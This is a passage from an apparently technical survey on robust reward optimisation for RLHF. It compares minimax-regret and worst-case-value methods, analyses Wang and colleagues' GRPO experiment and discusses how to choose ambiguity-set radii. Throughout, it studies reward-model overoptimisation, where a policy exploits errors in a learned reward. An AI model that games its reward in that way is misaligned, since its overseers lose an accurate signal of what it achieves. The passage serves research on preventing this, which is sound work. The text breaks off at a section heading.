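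In a small grid world with uneven data, Robust DPO earned a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and broke safety constraints 73% less often. The language-model test used a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and replaced the comparison counts with a score based on the policy's confidence. Accuracy at identifying the preferred response stayed at 58%, with a confidence interval of roughly 48% to 67%. Most preference datasets for language models contain only one or a few comparisons per prompt, so the graph that works in a grid world would have very little data to use.

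## Minimising worst-case regret instead of maximising worst-case value

A policy may have a low worst-case value because it is poor, or because some reward in the ambiguity set is low for every policy. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that worst-case value does not distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a prompt has a cautious response and a bold one. Under one possible reward, the cautious response is worth 0.1 and the bold one 0. Under another, they are worth 1 and 3. Worst-case value favours the cautious response, which is better by 0.1 under the first reward, where both do poorly, but worse by 2 under the second.

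Wang and colleagues propose minimising worst-case regret instead. In the example, the largest regret is 2 for the cautious response and 0.1 for the bold one. They show that the problem has a simple solution for a single prompt and turn that solution into a bonus added to the learned reward. But the bonus mainly protects against missing responses that the reward model underrates, while overoptimisation comes from responses that it overrates.

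### Minimax regret and why it is hard to compute

The minimax-regret policy solves

$$\min_\pi\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big[\max_{\pi'}J_r(\pi')-J_r(\pi)\Big],$$

where $\pi'$ is the policy that a planner who knew $r$ would choose. Both terms use the same reward, so the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt cancels without a reference policy.

The statistician Leonard Savage described this criterion in 1951. Regan and Boutilier applied it to MDPs with uncertain rewards in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012). In 20 random MDPs, a simulated user answered yes-or-no questions about the size of individual rewards. After the same number of questions, minimax-regret policies had much lower true regret than policies chosen for their worst-case value. Each criterion also guided the choice of the next question, so part of the gain came from better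 questions. The true rewards were drawn at random, so the test did not involve errors selected by optimisation.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) illustrates the drawback of maximising worst-case value with a newsvendor who buys newspapers for 0.1 and sells them for 2. The newsvendor orders about 117 newspapers when planning for the estimated demand, but about 112 when maximising worst-case value. The larger order earns more under most of the normal demand distributions in the ambiguity set. Its advantage under those distributions is also much larger than its shortfall under the others, because a missed sale loses much more money than an unsold newspaper.

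Worst-case regret is usually harder to compute than worst-case value. For a fixed policy and known transitions, the worst-case value is the minimum of a linear function of the reward. Regret also includes the value of the best policy under each reward, which is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. Maximising a convex function can require searching the corners of the ambiguity set, and a box around 50 separate rewards has about $10^{15}$ corners. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, cite a 2009 proof by Xu and Mannor that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard even when only the reward is uncertain. Regan and Boutilier write that dynamic programming does not seem to work for this problem, because it would let the adversary choose rewards separately at each step.

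Rectangular sets make worst-case value tractable to maximise, but Engelen and colleagues prove that when transitions are uncertain, finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard even for state-action-rectangular sets. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves that the problem is also NP-hard for a finite list of possible MDPs.

### The adversary for a single prompt

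The ambiguity set of Wang and colleagues is an $L_1$ ball around each prompt's learned rewards. If a prompt has $n$ possible responses, the set contains every reward with

$$\sum_{i=1}^n|r_i-\hat r_i|\le\delta .$$

The analysis starts from a Wasserstein ball, a set of probability distributions over rewards that are close to the learned one. Expected reward depends only on the mean of such a distribution, so the problem reduces to the $L_1$ ball.

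The adversary has a separate budget for each prompt, and Wang and colleagues assume that the policy's response probabilities can be set freely for each prompt, so each prompt can be solved separately. Under any given reward, the best policy for one prompt is to always give one particular response. There are therefore only $n$ policies to compare with, and a formula gives the worst reward for each. This simplification would not be possible with a coupled set.

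If the comparison is with always giving response $i$, the adversary can do the most harm by raising that response's reward by the full $\delta$. The policy then misses the extra $\delta$ whenever it gives a different response, so its worst-case regret is

$$\max_i\big\{\hat r_i-\langle\pi,\hat r\rangle+\delta(1-\pi_i)\big\}.$$

Under worst-case regret, the adversary picks the response with the largest $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$, which scores well but which the policy seldom gives, so regret mainly measures the danger of neglecting a good response. Under worst-case value with the same ball, the adversary instead lowers the reward of the policy's most common response, for a penalty of $\delta\max_i\pi_i$, so worst-case value measures the danger of relying on a bad response.

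A sup-norm ball of half the radius leads to the same minimax-regret policies, although it has no effect on training under worst-case value.

### The allocation rule

Rank the responses from the highest learned reward to the lowest, and write $(z)_+$ for $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Theorem 3.5 in the paper computes a threshold $t^*$ in two steps. The first finds the level $t_0$ at which the scores above it exceed it by $\delta$ in total:

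$$\sum_i(\hat r_i-t_0)_+=\delta .$$

The second adds up how far the responses above $t_0$ fall short of the top score. If the total is no more than $\delta$, then $t^*=t_0$. Otherwise $t^*$ is the lowest threshold above $t_0$ that brings the total down to $\delta$ or less.

Each response other than the top one then has probability $(\hat r_i-t^*)_+/\delta$, and the top response has the rest.

Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have learned rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and let $\delta=0.5$. A's reward exceeds 0.65 by 0.35 and B's exceeds it by 0.15. These excesses sum to $\delta$, so $t_0=0.65$. B's reward is only 0.2 below A's, so the second step changes nothing. B's probability is $0.15/0.5=0.3$, C's is 0 and A's is 0.7.

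The value rule maximises $\langle\pi,\hat r\rangle-\delta\max_i\pi_i$. Its solution always splits probability evenly among some number of top responses. The worst-case value is $1-0.5=0.5$ with A alone, $0.9-0.25=0.65$ with A and B, and 0.5 with all three, so the rule gives A and B probability 0.5 each.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected learned reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
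| Always A (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Regret rule (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Value rule (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

By the standard of regret, the value rule is worse here than trusting the reward model completely.

The second step of the theorem matters when many responses score almost as well as the best one. Suppose one response scores 1.0, 100 others score 0.9, and $\delta=5$. The 100 fall short of the top score by 10 in total, which is more than $\delta$, so the threshold rises to 0.9 and the regret rule always gives the top response. The value rule spreads its probability evenly over all 101. Spreading does little to reduce worst-case regret, because any one of the 100 could be worth 5.9, and a policy that gives each of them 1% of the time would still miss most of that gain.

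### From the rule to a bonus in GRPO

Nobody can list all the responses to a prompt, so Wang and colleagues turn the rule into a change to the reward used in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a variant of PPO that needs no second network to estimate values. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ responses from the current policy, scores them and standardises the scores within the group:

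$$A_k=\frac{\hat r_k-\text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

Training then makes responses with positive $A_k$ more likely and those with negative $A_k$ less likely, and it limits how much each step can gain by changing a response's probability.

Apart from a constant, minimising worst-case regret means maximising

$$\langle\pi,\hat r\rangle-\max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i).$$

A small increase in $\pi_i$ raises the first term at the rate $\hat r_i$. If response $i$ attains the maximum, the second term adds $\delta$ to that rate. The gradient is therefore the same as in ordinary training with a bonus of $\delta$ on the response the adversary would pick. In the three-response example, if the policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$ is 0.55 for A and 0.75 for B. B has the larger value and gets the bonus, so its reward becomes 1.3 and training shifts probability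 towards it. At 70% and 30%, both values are 0.65 and the policy is in balance.

The response with the maximum value over all possible responses is probably not in the sample. One version of the method instead gives the whole bonus to the response with the largest value in the sample. With 16 responses and a bonus of 40, the setting that Wang and colleagues used for a fixed radius, the bonus is much larger than score differences of a few points. After standardisation, the response that receives it has an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26, almost regardless of their learned rewards.

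Their preferred version replaces the maximum with a softened one,

$$\tau\log\sum_i\exp\!\big((\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau\big),$$

which divides the bonus among responses in proportion to $\exp((\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau)$. Training can then estimate the shares from a sample. The softened maximum exceeds the true one by up to $\tau\log n$. With 100,000 possible tokens and responses of 128 tokens, $n$ is $10^{640}$. At the temperature used in the experiment, $\tau=2$, the limit on the error is then about 2,900, far more than the differences between rewards. A lower temperature reduces this limit, but it also concentrates the weights on fewer samples and makes the estimate noisier.

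Whole responses have extremely small probabilities, so the method rescales them to sum to one within each group. With $\tilde\pi_k$ as the rescaled probability and $\tilde\delta$ as the correspondingly rescaled radius, the bonus is

$$\tilde\delta\,G\,w_k\,\tilde\pi_k,\qquad w_k\propto\frac{1}{\tilde\pi_k}\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r_k-\tilde\delta\,\tilde\pi_k}{\tau}\Big),$$

where the weights $w_k$ sum to one. This formula is very sensitive to unlikely responses. If 16 responses have equal scores and equal probabilities, each gets a bonus of 2.5 at $\tilde\delta=40$. If one of them is a thousand times less likely than the rest, its bonus is 0.04 and the others get 0.01. A response of 128 tokens becomes a thousand times less likely when each token is only about 5% less likely, so differences of this size should be common. If the code follows the published formula, the bonus was probably negligible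 in many groups, which makes it harder to say what produced the experimental gain.

The extra computation is small, because the policy already calculates each token's probability when it generates a response.

### When the learned ranking is correct, and when it is wrong

Wang and colleagues prove in Theorem 6.1 that if the learned reward ranks every response to a prompt correctly, the regret rule achieves at least as much true reward as the value rule with the same radius, even if the scores themselves are wrong. The proof shows that, for any $j$, the regret rule gives the top $j$ responses at least as much total probability as the value rule does. Because the ranking is correct, moving probability to higher-ranked responses cannot reduce the true reward.

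If the ranking is correct, though, ordinary optimisation does even better because it always gives the top response. In the three-response example with accurate scores, ordinary optimisation earns 1.00, the regret rule 0.94 and the value rule 0.90. The theorem thus compares how much the two rules lose when protection is unnecessary, and it gives no reason to expect the regret rule to beat ordinary GRPO.

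The regret rule also does not address wrong rankings, which make overoptimisation harmful. In the example, the regret rule's true reward minus the value rule's is 0.2 times the amount by which A's true worth exceeds B's, so the regret rule is better exactly when A is truly better than B. If A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.8, the regret rule earns 0.59 and the value rule earns 0.65.

The loss can be much larger when many responses score nearly as well as the best. In the example with 101 responses, suppose the reward model overrates the top one by 5, which is within the radius, so its true value is −4. The regret rule still always gives that response and loses 4.9 compared with any of the others, while the value rule loses 0.05 on average.

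An ambiguity set that accounts for coverage would not necessarily solve this problem. In the earlier example, with scores of 1.0, 1.4 and 5.0 and margins of error of 0.1, 0.9 and 4.5, maximising worst-case value picked the response with the score of 1.0. Minimising worst-case regret instead favours the poorly understood response with the score of 5.0, because its wide margin of error means it might be worth 9.5. The minimax-regret policy gives that response 83% of the time and the response with the score of 1.4 the rest of the time.

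Fiechtner and Blanchet discuss a related criticism, that regret rules can become more optimistic as the ambiguity set grows. They reply that whether a rule should do so depends on whether the possible gains or losses are larger. For a newsvendor who buys newspapers cheaply, it makes sense to order more when demand is uncertain. In RLHF, the highest scores on unfamiliar responses are often errors that optimisation has selected, so it is riskier to treat the upper end of the margin as a real opportunity.

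Wang and colleagues also compare the two rules through coverage. For this comparison, they use a different set, in which the average absolute error over the data is at most $\varepsilon$, and consider only policies that stay near the initial one. The value rule's regret is then at most $2\varepsilon$ times the largest ratio $\pi^*(y)/\mu(y)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy in this class and $\mu$ is the data distribution. For the regret rule, the ratio becomes

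$$\max_{\pi'}\max_y\frac{|\pi'(y)-\pi^*(y)|}{\mu(y)},$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over every policy that is best under some reward in the set.

This bound is smaller if the candidate policies are similar. Suppose the best policy gives a response 30% of the time, that response makes up 1% of the data, and every candidate gives it between 25% and 35% of the time. For that response, the value rule's ratio is 30 and the regret rule's is 5. But the regret rule's bound can be much larger. Suppose instead that there are two responses, which make up 90% and 10% of the data. If the best policy always gives the first, but a policy that always gives the second might also be best, the ratio is 1.1 for the value rule and 10 for the regret rule. The regret rule's guarantee therefore depends on how well the data cover every plausible competitor, not only the best policy.

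### A large radius leads to a uniform policy

As the radius grows, the regret rule spreads its probability more evenly, and in the limit it gives every response the same probability.

| Radius $\delta$ | Regret rule (A, B, C) | Value rule (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.35, 0.34, 0.31 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

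Once every response has some probability, the regret rule becomes

$$\pi_i=\frac1n+\frac{\hat r_i-\bar r}{\delta},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average learned reward over all $n$ responses. (Wang and colleagues say that this happens when the scores exceed the lowest score by less than $\delta$ in total. Their theorem also requires that the scores fall short of the highest by no more than $\delta$ in total, which fails in the example with 101 responses.)

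An even mix is a reasonable hedge among three sensible answers, but a language model's possible responses include every string of tokens, almost all of them gibberish, so a uniform policy would be useless. The problem also arises at less extreme settings. With the rescaling that Wang and colleagues use, their fixed radius of 40 for a group of 16 corresponds to $\delta=2.5n$. If no score is more than 2.5 from the average, the exact rule at that radius would give each string at most twice its probability under the uniform policy.

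Training does not reach this solution because GRPO uses only responses sampled from the current policy. The preference for fluent text therefore comes from the starting policy rather than the objective. Like the unweighted $L_2$ ball, the $L_1$ ball does not account for where the comparisons were made.

Measuring regret against a fixed baseline avoids the uniform limit. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, maximise the worst-case improvement over a policy already in use. Their method departs from the baseline in states where the model is accurate and follows it where the model is too uncertain. They also explain why both policies must be evaluated under the same model. A common test accepts a new policy only if its worst case is better than the baseline's best case, and with a large ambiguity set even the baseline can fail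 this test when compared with itself.

With the $L_1$ ball, measuring value relative to the reference policy changes the objective to $\langle\pi-\pi_{\text{ref}},\hat r\rangle-\delta\max_i|\pi_i-\pi_{\text{ref},i}|$. In the three-response example, the optimal policy is then exactly the reference policy for any radius above 0.8. Similarly, when uncertainty about the reward is large enough, training leaves a language model unchanged. The policy may therefore miss a much better response, and minimax regret tries to limit that loss.

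### The experiment

Wang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on prompts from a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The learned reward came from a model with 184 million parameters, fine-tuned on 20,000 comparisons labelled by the gold reward model. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of new pairs. They ran each method with five random seeds for 300 updates, with no KL penalty. The regret method's radius grew as the policy moved away from its starting point.

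The table shows the highest gold reward each method reached, measured as an improvement over the initial policy, along with the learned reward and KL divergence at that point.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Learned reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Ensemble, mean less variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
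| Regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Regret, shared bonus and growing radius | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

The full regret method reached a peak 13% higher than GRPO's and 81% higher than worst-case value's. Its KL divergence was almost the same as worst-case value's, so distance from the initial policy does not explain the gap between them. But regret training did not remove overoptimisation. Wang and colleagues note that every method could lose gold reward after moving too far from the initial policy.

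Both ensembles did worse than plain PPO and GRPO, as did two other defences, BSPO and InfoRM, which peaked at 0.96 and 0.87. Coste and colleagues had found that ensembles helped, but they compared each ensemble with single reward models of the same kind. Here the ensemble members were five small text encoders, while PPO and GRPO used the stronger 184-million-parameter model. The ensembles also ran without the small KL penalty that Coste and colleagues needed to prevent overoptimisation under PPO. These results are therefore weak evidence of how regret training compares with a well-built ensemble.

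The comparison with worst-case value is better controlled, since both methods used the same reward model and training code. But Wang and colleagues chose the regret method's settings from a grid that covered fixed and growing radii, single and shared bonuses, and several temperatures. The value method had a fixed radius, and they describe no similar search for it, so some of the gap may come from tuning. The version of the regret method that gave the whole bonus to one response scored below GRPO, so the regret objective alone does not guarantee an advantage over ordinary training.

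The gold model never scored responses for policy updates, but it labelled the data for the learned reward, helped to calibrate the radius, guided the choice of settings and determined which point counted as each run's peak. A developer with only human comparisons would not have such a model available throughout training. No people rated the responses, so the results do not show whether users would prefer the new policy.

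The experiments were also small in scale, with responses of at most 128 tokens and training that adjusted only a small set of added weights. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other learned rewards, whose agreement with the gold model was 73.6% and 95.2%. Overoptimisation was more severe with the less accurate reward, and they report that the regret method had more room to help there. All the methods performed similarly with the more accurate reward.

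## What happens when the ambiguity set is too small or too large

Maximising worst-case value and minimising worst-case regret both require a radius for the ambiguity set, and their guarantees hold only if the set contains the true reward. A set that is too small leaves out errors that optimisation can exploit, but making it too large can rule out real improvements. Developers can rarely tell from comparisons alone which has happened, so they choose the radius either by assumption or with an evaluator better than the reward model.

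### When the true reward lies outside the set

Let $r'$ be the reward in the set that is nearest to the true reward, and write $r^*=r'-\eta v$. Here $\eta$ is the distance between the two, and $v$ is an error of length one in the norm that defines the set. Where $v$ is positive, even $r'$ overrates the output. Applying the three-line regret proof to $r'$ and then correcting each policy's value for the difference gives

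$$J_{r^*}(\pi^*)-J_{r^*}(\pi_{\text{rob}})\ \le\ 2w(\pi^*)+\eta\,\langle d_{\pi_{\text{rob}}}-d_{\pi^*},\,v\rangle .$$

The new term is $\eta$ times the chosen policy's extra exposure, which is how much more often it produces the outputs that $v$ overrates, compared with the best policy. This exposure stays moderate if the set already penalises those outputs, but otherwise nothing in the robust objective stops it from growing.

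In the earlier example of a data-weighted ball, responses A and B had learned rewards of 1.0 and 1.5, and B made up 1% of the data. Suppose A's learned reward is correct but B's true reward is −0.5, so the root-mean-square error is 0.2. With a radius of 0.2, the robust policy gives B 3.6% of the time and loses 0.05. With a radius of 0.02, it always gives B and loses 1.5. The true reward is only 0.18 outside this smaller ball, but the bound allows an extra loss of 1.8, because always giving a response with a 1% share of the data means an exposure of $1/\sqrt{0.01}=10$.

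Ordinary training corresponds to the smallest possible ambiguity set, which contains only the learned reward. Yan and colleagues show that this can fail even with perfect annotators. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, an ideal annotator compared the best response to each prompt with two others. The reward model and the policy trained on it were both far from optimal, because most responses appeared in no comparison. Adding three reward models with different random seeds, and mixing their worst case with the learned reward, was enough for training to find the optimal policy.

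### How reward error grows as the policy moves

A radius fitted on comparison data describes errors on outputs like those in the data. Suppose a reward model overrates 0.01% of the reference policy's responses by 10 and scores the rest perfectly. The root-mean-square error is 0.1, but a sample of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing no overrated ones, so the measured error is usually zero. Training then moves the policy towards the overrated responses.

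Wang and colleagues bound the error by the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy $\pi_0$. For a single prompt, let $h(y)=|\hat r(y)-r^*(y)|$ be the size of the error. For any $\lambda>0$, define a distribution that favours responses with large errors:

$$q(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda h(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big].$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so

$$0\le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\lambda\,\mathbb E_\pi[h]+\log Z,$$

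and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi[h]\ \le\ \frac1\lambda\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\log\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\lambda h}\big]\Big].$$

This is a form of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. The last term depends only on the initial policy, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a constant and let the radius grow with the KL divergence:

$$\tilde\delta=\tilde\delta_0+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

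Here $\tilde\delta_0$ is a starting radius and $\alpha$ is a tuned coefficient in place of $1/\lambda$.

Holding $\lambda$ fixed makes the bound looser than necessary. If the errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best $\lambda$ for each KL gives a bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2(\mathrm{KL}+\log 2)}$. With $\sigma=0.2$, this bound grows 3.5-fold, from 0.46 at a KL of 2 to 1.6 at a KL of 32, while a radius proportional to KL grows 16-fold. Proportional growth suits errors with exponential tails, which are heavier than normal tails.

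The bound also concerns a different quantity from the radius. The distance between the learned and true rewards does not depend on the policy, so a fixed $L_1$ ball either contains the true reward throughout training or never does. The policy's exposure to the errors, however, grows. A data-weighted ball accounts for this with a fixed radius because its penalty rises with the chi-square divergence. The $L_1$ ball weights all responses equally, so Wang and colleagues have to enlarge it during training to get a similar effect.

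In benchmark tests by Yan and colleagues, the smaller of two ambiguity sets did slightly better after 200 steps and the larger one after 800. This fits the idea that longer training needs a larger set.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL bound gives no guarantee if $\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[e^{\lambda h}]$ is infinite. This happens for every $\lambda$ when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their tail probability falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, policies can achieve arbitrarily high learned reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

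Their construction picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$. This raises the average score by about $c$ or more. If $\bar F(t)$ is the reference policy's probability of scoring above $t$, the KL divergence is at most about $(c/t)\log(1/\bar F(t))$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks towards zero. For $c=10$, two examples give these values:

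| Threshold $t$ | New probability of scoring above $t$ | KL, power-law tail ($\bar F=t^{-3}$) | KL, exponential tail ($\bar F=e^{-t}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can hardly change when the KL divergence is near zero, so almost all the gain is error. With the exponential tail, a cap on KL limits the gain, but a KL penalty with a weight below 1 does not, because the gain and the divergence both grow in proportion to $c$.

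Kwa and colleagues also give a case in which KL regularisation works. If the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, the optimal policy's true reward rises without limit as the penalty weight $\beta$ falls to zero. Their published proof assumes the limit it is meant to establish, but there is a direct argument when the necessary averages are finite. The optimal policy weights each response by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, the product of a factor for the true reward and a factor for the error. Because the two are independent, the error factor doesn't change the distribution of true rewards, so the policy improves as much as it would if it were optimised for the true reward.

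Gao and colleagues' curves show that real errors do not behave this way, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on the true reward. In one of their examples, true rewards are standard normal, and errors have a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 and are zero otherwise. The errors average zero at every level of true reward, but the very highest scores come almost entirely from responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1. Selecting only those scores therefore leaves the average true reward no higher than 1.

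To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with open reward models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. Scores on the Llama text looked roughly normal, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were consistent with either light or heavy tails. The researchers then searched for high-scoring token sequences. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in score. The search could cover only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences.

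*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* examines cases that Kwa and colleagues did not find, using deliberately heavy-tailed rewards and attacks that search for tokens with inflated scores. In both, penalties based on higher-order Rényi divergences kept the learned reward closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did. The paper also bounds the score of best-of-$n$ selection by a term that grows as $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, where $\theta$ is 2 for normal tails and below 1 for heavy ones. Going from 10 samples to 1,000 multiplies this term by 1.7 for normal tails and by 9 for $\theta=\tfrac12$.

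The chi-square bound on the average error is $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ times the root-mean-square error. It requires only that the root-mean-square error be finite, which is a much weaker assumption than the KL bound requires. But $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At a KL of 32, about where Wang and colleagues' regret method peaked, that is at least 8.9 million. With a root-mean-square error of 0.2, the chi-square bound is then at least 1.8 million, while the KL bound is 1.6 if the errors are normally distributed. For policies this far from the data, a useful bound requires some assumption about errors on outputs that are rare in the data.

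Another remedy is to cap the learned reward, which removes its heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues warn that capping can introduce a new error. Trading profits, for example, really are heavy-tailed, so an agent trained on capped profits has no reason to take account of very large gains or losses.

### What happens as the set grows

An oversized set has different effects depending on its shape. For a single prompt, the limits are as follows.

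| Ambiguity set | Policy as the set grows |
|---|---|
| Sup-norm ball, no baseline | always the response with the highest learned reward |
| $L_1$ or $L_2$ ball, no baseline | equal probability for every response |
| $L_1$ ball, minimising regret | equal probability for every response |
| Data-weighted ball | the policy that produced the data |
| Any norm ball, with value measured from the reference policy | the reference policy |
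| The set implied by a KL penalty | the reference policy |
| Intervals from comparison counts | always the response with the narrowest interval |
| Ellipsoid in the last layer, with reference responses | any policy whose average embedding matches theirs |

Returning to the reference policy is safe but gives up any gains that training could have made. This loss can matter, since with Xu and colleagues' pessimistic reward model, the policy did better without a KL penalty than with one.

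A slight error in the radius can make the difference between useful training and none. With a data-weighted ball measured from the data policy, training on a single prompt changes nothing if the radius exceeds the standard deviation of the learned reward. If the radius is slightly smaller, the policy moves until some response reaches zero probability, because the gain and the penalty both grow in proportion to the size of the move. When the lowest score is two standard deviations below the mean, the learned reward rises by at least half a standard deviation. Penalties proportional to the chi-square divergence itself avoid this abrupt change, because for small moves they grow with the square of the move's size.

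### Radii from confidence levels

The radius can come from statistical theory instead of tuning, as in Zhan and colleagues' likelihood set and Zhu and colleagues' ellipsoid. But if the true reward is outside the model class, or annotators do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, more data can make the set worse by shrinking it around the wrong reward.

Suppose 90% of annotators value response A at 0.5 more than B, and the other 10% value B at 5 more than A. B's mean reward is therefore higher by 0.05. Annotators still choose A 56% of the time, so a single Bradley–Terry model estimates that A leads by 0.24. With 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.15 to 0.64 and contains the true value of −0.05. With 10,000 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from 0.21 to 0.28 and excludes it.

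### Radii from a stronger evaluator

Wang and colleagues propose calibrating the radius more directly. They sample responses from the initial policy for a small pilot set of prompts, score them with both the learned and the gold reward models, and set the starting radius from the total difference per prompt. They then tune $\alpha$ and the other settings against the gold model on held-out prompts. The pilot measures error only on the initial policy's own responses, where it is likely to be smallest, so $\alpha$ has to account for any further error that arises as the policy changes during training.

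The reported runs suggest that the radius was not an estimate of reward error. The appendix gives the growing radius as $\alpha$ times the KL divergence, with no starting term, so the pilot seems to have played no part in the best result. The researchers tried $\alpha$ values of 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and fixed radii of 10, 20 and 40. They chose the largest value in each case, so larger ones might have done better. By the published formula, the growing radius was about 320 when the KL divergence reached 32. With groups of 16 responses, this allows an average error of 20 per response, although the learned reward had risen by only 2.5 since the start of training.

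Choosing the radius this way requires an evaluator stronger than the reward model, which limits what the method can offer. A developer with such an evaluator could also use it to stop ordinary training at its peak, or to label more comparisons and improve the learned reward. Wang and colleagues compared every method at its peak, so their benchmark shows a gain beyond early stopping, but not how well a radius chosen without the gold model would have worked. Laidlaw and colleagues' choice of a penalty weight for ORPO has the same limitation. Developers can't choose the radius this way when no evaluator is clearly better than the reward model, which is when they most need protection.

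### Choosing a set by its worst-case value

Liu, Sun and Zheng tried to choose the set without using the true reward. They trained max-min policies at nine correlation levels in each of four environments, where a lower $\rho$ means a more pessimistic set. This is the true reward at seven of the levels:

| $\rho$ in training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
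| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.0 | −79.7 | 5.96 |
| 0.1 | −1,428 | −18.5 | −169.3 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | −750 | −19.3 | −118.3 | 7.68 |
| 0.4 | −733 | −19.2 | −113.5 | 8.24 |
| 0.5 | −1,034 | −13.8 | −125.1 | 7.38 |
| 0.7 | −1,399 | −11.0 | −51.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | −1,359 | −11.2 | −33.3 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | −1,337 | −11.1 | −48.2 | 0.37 |

Only 13 of the 36 policies earned more true reward than the reference policy, and the levels that worked differed between tasks. In the traffic and tomato tasks, policies trained at high levels did badly, which is consistent with relying too much on the proxy. At a level of 0.1, all four policies did much worse than the reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng attribute this to excessive caution, but a fully cautious policy would have matched the reference policy's worst-case value of 0, and these policies scored between −1.3 and −74,400. Poor optimisation is a more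 likely reason, because at low levels the penalty dominates the objective, and training computes the penalty from an estimated density ratio.

The researchers' rule was to pick the level whose policy had the best worst-case value over that level's own ambiguity set. They chose 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose and 0.4 for both the tomato task and the language model. In the glucose task, 0.8 would have given a much better true reward than 0.9. In the tomato task, the rule favoured 0.2 over 0.4, with a worst-case value of −0.72 against −1.37. The policy trained at 0.4 made far fewer visits to state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, which may be why the researchers chose it.

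Worst-case values from different sets are not comparable. If one set contains another, no policy can have a higher worst-case value over the larger set than over the smaller one. Similarly, any policy that raises the learned reward has a better worst-case value at a higher correlation level. For example, the traffic policy trained at 0.3 scores −2,795 when tested at 0.1, −268 at 0.3 and −22 at 0.9. With perfect optimisation, the rule would never select a lower level over the highest one in the grid, even though the highest level gives the least protection. It selected lower levels in most tasks only because training at the highest level had gone badly.

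Testing every policy on the same set removes this bias but may still not identify a good policy. At a test level of 0.4, the tomato policy trained at 0.1 had a better worst-case value than the one trained at 0.4 (−1.12 against −1.37) but a lower true reward (0.13 against 8.24).

Liu, Sun and Zheng acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the correlation level, and they suggest two untested methods. One is to measure the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's outputs and train at the lower end of a confidence interval for the correlation. If 100 outputs give a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval is 0.46 to 0.71. Such a sample can still miss rare errors. In the example where the reward model overrates 0.01% of responses, most samples would show a perfect correlation. The other method is to compare a policy at each level with the best policy for that level and minimise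 the largest shortfall, which removes the automatic advantage of smaller sets.

### Calibrating uncertainty away from the data

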